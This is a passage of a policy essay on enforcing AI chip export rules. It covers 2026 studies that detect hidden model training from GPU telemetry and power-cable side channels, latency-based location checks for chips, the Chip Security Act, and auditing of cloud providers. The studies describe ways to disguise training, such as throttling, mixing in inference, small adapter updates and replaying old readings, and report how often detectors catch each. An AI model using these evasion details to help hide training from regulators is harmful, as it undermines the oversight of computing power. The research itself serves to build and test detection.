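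Total electricity use is a much cruder measure. A data centre cannot hide from its power company that it runs thousands of chips, but Ansari points out that climate simulations and financial modelling also use a lot of power.

### Telling training from other work

Earlier researchers had identified AI training with about 95 percent accuracy when nobody was trying to hide it. In 2026 two groups tested how well such detection works against deliberate attempts to hide the training.

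Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, taught a program to recognise model training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. The program learned from examples in about 1,400 recorded runs on nine types of chip. Some runs trained models, some used finished models, and others did unrelated work such as rendering video or mining cryptocurrency.

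The researchers then tried to evade the detector by slowing the chips down, mixing training with inference and imitating other kinds of work. They did this in five rounds, retraining the detector after each. To test it on evasion methods absent from its training data, they left out each of 20 families of evasion in turn.

The detector was right 98.2 percent of the time across all the data. Its accuracy averaged 95.2 percent on unfamiliar tricks, or 92.2 percent when the researchers included tricks they had designed by studying earlier detectors for weaknesses. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest cases.

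Even with the best of these figures, the detector would raise many false alarms if secret training were rare. It caught 98.9 percent of training runs but also flagged about 3 percent of other work. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were secret training runs, it would flag about 99 of them, along with about 300 other jobs. A provider could reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but the detector would then miss more training runs.

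The readings are also only as trustworthy as whoever controls the software that reports them. This is a small problem when a customer rents part of a machine that the provider manages. It is a bigger problem when the customer rents whole machines and installs its own operating system, and bigger still when the data centre's operator wants to deceive a regulator. The operator could replay old readings from permitted work while the chips did something else.

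Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by measuring from outside. They clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their detector distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training appeared when the program adjusted the model's internal numbers.

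Researchers tried four ways of disguising training as inference, and the detector caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth, which combined long stretches of inference with brief updates to a small add-on to the model, only 48 to 88 percent of the time. The rate rose to at least 98 percent after the researchers added a rule aimed at the brief dip in power that each update causes. Because they wrote the rule after seeing the trick, the improvement is little evidence of how the detector would handle a new disguise. However, training a small add-on adapts an existing model and is of limited use for building a new model.

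Disguising a training run also cut its speed by 28 to 69 percent, so a run that would normally take five months could take between seven and sixteen. A company in a hurry might prefer to rent chips somewhere without sensors.

Both studies were small compared with the rentals that worry BIS. Gargiulo and Kulp tested one chip, and Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight together, while Tencent's contract in Japan covers 15,000. Putting a sensor on every power cable would require an inspector on site, probably all the time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* calls such close access unlikely under any realistic agreement.

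### Could a detector police the recommender exemption?

The November rule's main limit depends on how much computing power a data centre supplies, but the recommender exemption depends on what the customer does with it. Detecting training with the new detectors would not establish whether the exemption applies, because companies train recommender systems too, and retrain them often as users' tastes change. If ByteDance said it was using its chips in Malaysia only to recommend videos, evidence of training would not disprove the claim. An inspector would have to distinguish training a recommender from training a language model.

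It might be possible to tell many recommenders from language models by their readings, because many recommenders spend much of their time looking up entries in huge tables of users and products, which uses memory more heavily than calculation. But some newer recommenders have the same basic design as language models, so their readings may look much more alike. Neither study set out to make this distinction. Gargiulo and Kulp's AI recordings were all of language models, and Rahman and Tajdari's examples are mostly language, image and speech models.

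Network traffic would probably be more useful evidence. A working recommender has to receive data on what viewers watch and send back suggestions, so its traffic should rise and fall with the number of people using the app. The provider could compare that traffic with the number of chips the customer says it needs. ByteDance could still train a language model on some of the same chips at night, and the provider would then have to ask why they were so busy when few people were using the app.

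### Measuring distance with time

Governments can check a chip's location more easily than what it is doing. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that GPS signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. Most proposals therefore measure how long the chip takes to respond to a message.

A trusted computer at a known address, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, so another machine can't answer in its place, and sends it back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after one millisecond, the signal spent at most half a millisecond going each way, so the chip is within 100 km of the server:

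maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels faster through air, so the limit would be 150 km if the chip had a direct radio link. Winding cables, busy networks and slow processing add time, so they can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

If a chip that is supposed to be in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, replies to a server in Singapore within a millisecond, it cannot be in China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. But a 26-millisecond reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved, because the network may be slow. The server can repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply. It can also compare results with other servers, since the chip must be within the distance that each server's result allows.

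*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a small test of this approach on a rented machine. Response times ruled out 9 of 11 false locations around the world, but were consistent with the other two as well as the true one.

According to Voltgrid News, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that a chip's location can be verified to within about 20 miles at best. Members of Tang and Tran's working group described early prototypes as accurate to a few hundred miles. Either is good enough to tell Malaysia from China, but a few hundred miles would be too imprecise for a data centre in Hanoi, which is about 150 km (90 miles) from the Chinese border. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests combining several kinds of network evidence in such places.

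Setting up the system would take some work but no new chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes adding the function to advanced chips with a software update and placing landmark servers near the main groups of data centres. IAPS, the think tank that wants managed platforms in the Remote Access Security Act, argued for the method in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. IAPS considered delay checks much less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

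CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026) concludes that location checks would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to their shortcomings. A chip that stops responding may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or disconnected for security, so someone still has to check in person.

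Location checks would have been very useful in the Megaspeed case, where nobody could say what had happened to about 50,000 chips. They would not have flagged the chips INF Tech used, which were in Indonesia, as Indosat said, and would have responded promptly to a server in Jakarta. The checks measure the distance between the server and the chip, so they would not detect the customer in Shanghai, who connects separately.

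Timing the customer's own connection wouldn't solve the problem. If someone in Shanghai works through a machine in Kuala Lumpur, the data centre can measure the delay only as far as Kuala Lumpur. Longer pauses between commands might suggest that the user is farther away, but a training run needs few commands once it has started.

Location checks could still help with the November rule indirectly. They would give BIS a current list of the data centres that hold more than 757 H100s, and BIS could start its questions about customers with those data centres.

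### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes that version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Commerce could choose response-time checks, periodic audits or inventories. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill does not require inspections to be unannounced, so a data centre could prepare for them. The objection is a good one, because China's control over the timing of computer inspections in 1998 created the same weakness.

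The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. The company already has its own location software, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

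The bill does not require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", which would stop a chip working outside a permitted area. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, quotes the clause that says this.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

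Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. Another measure, the AI Overwatch Act, addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. The Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law, but on 4 December the defence bill still had to pass both houses and go to the president.

### Trade secrets and privacy

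Egan and Heim thought that governments could control large rentals without sacrificing privacy, because providers already have the billing records. This is largely true for learning how much computing power a customer uses, but less so for learning why. Some providers offer "confidential computing", which encrypts a customer's work so that even the provider can't read it. AI developers buy it to protect models worth billions of dollars.

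Physical signals from a chip can also reveal details of a customer's model. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used such signals to work out a neural network's design and some of its parameters. A sensor used to show that a company is training a model might therefore help a competitor copy the model. Gargiulo and Kulp's own detector worked almost as well with only one in every 256 measurements, so an auditor might be able to keep less detailed recordings, though these could still reveal something.

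Searching for customers who split their work would affect more people. Tang and Tran's working group estimated that if a customer could divide a job among ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower. Providers would then have to compare payment details, working hours and usage patterns across many accounts, most of which belong to universities and ordinary companies.

Competing providers would also have to share information about their customers, which American antitrust law may restrict. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their customer lists without revealing the others. This works if a customer uses the same name with both companies, but it would find no match if the customer used a differently named shell company with each.

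Foreign governments such as Malaysia's may also object to an American company's software reporting from every data centre in their country. Tang and Tran warn that tighter monitoring can encourage countries to build computing capacity that the United States does not control.

### Who would check the logs?

A provider that wants to keep a Chinese customer has a reason to leave it out of its reports, so someone else has to check those reports. BIS can demand records as a licence condition, but it took years to work through a few hundred computer inspections in the late 1990s. Nvidia has better technical knowledge and already visits sites, but it wants to sell more chips to the companies it would inspect. McDonnell Douglas had a similar conflict of interest when it checked CATIC's machine tools, because it wanted to sell airliners to China.

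CSET recommends that BIS certify an independent organisation to run the servers for location checks, and that one body track where each chip should be, even after several resales. The same organisation could audit customer records, though it would need different skills and access to much more sensitive information. If data centres paid for the audits and could choose among several auditors, they might choose the one that would scrutinise them least.

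An auditor could check the logs by counting the chips in the building and comparing the total with the number in customers' contracts. If a data centre has 5,000 chips and reports customers for 3,000, either the other 2,000 are idle or a customer is missing from the list. The electricity bill would help show whether they are idle. A false name on a contract is harder to catch this way, because the number of chips would still match.

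The data centre's employees may know who is behind such a name, because they set up the accounts, answer the customer's calls and see which engineers turn up when something breaks. Egan and Heim propose rewards for employees who report violations, as the United States already offers in money-laundering cases. An employee in Malaysia would also need protection from being sacked or prosecuted for passing a customer's details to a foreign government.
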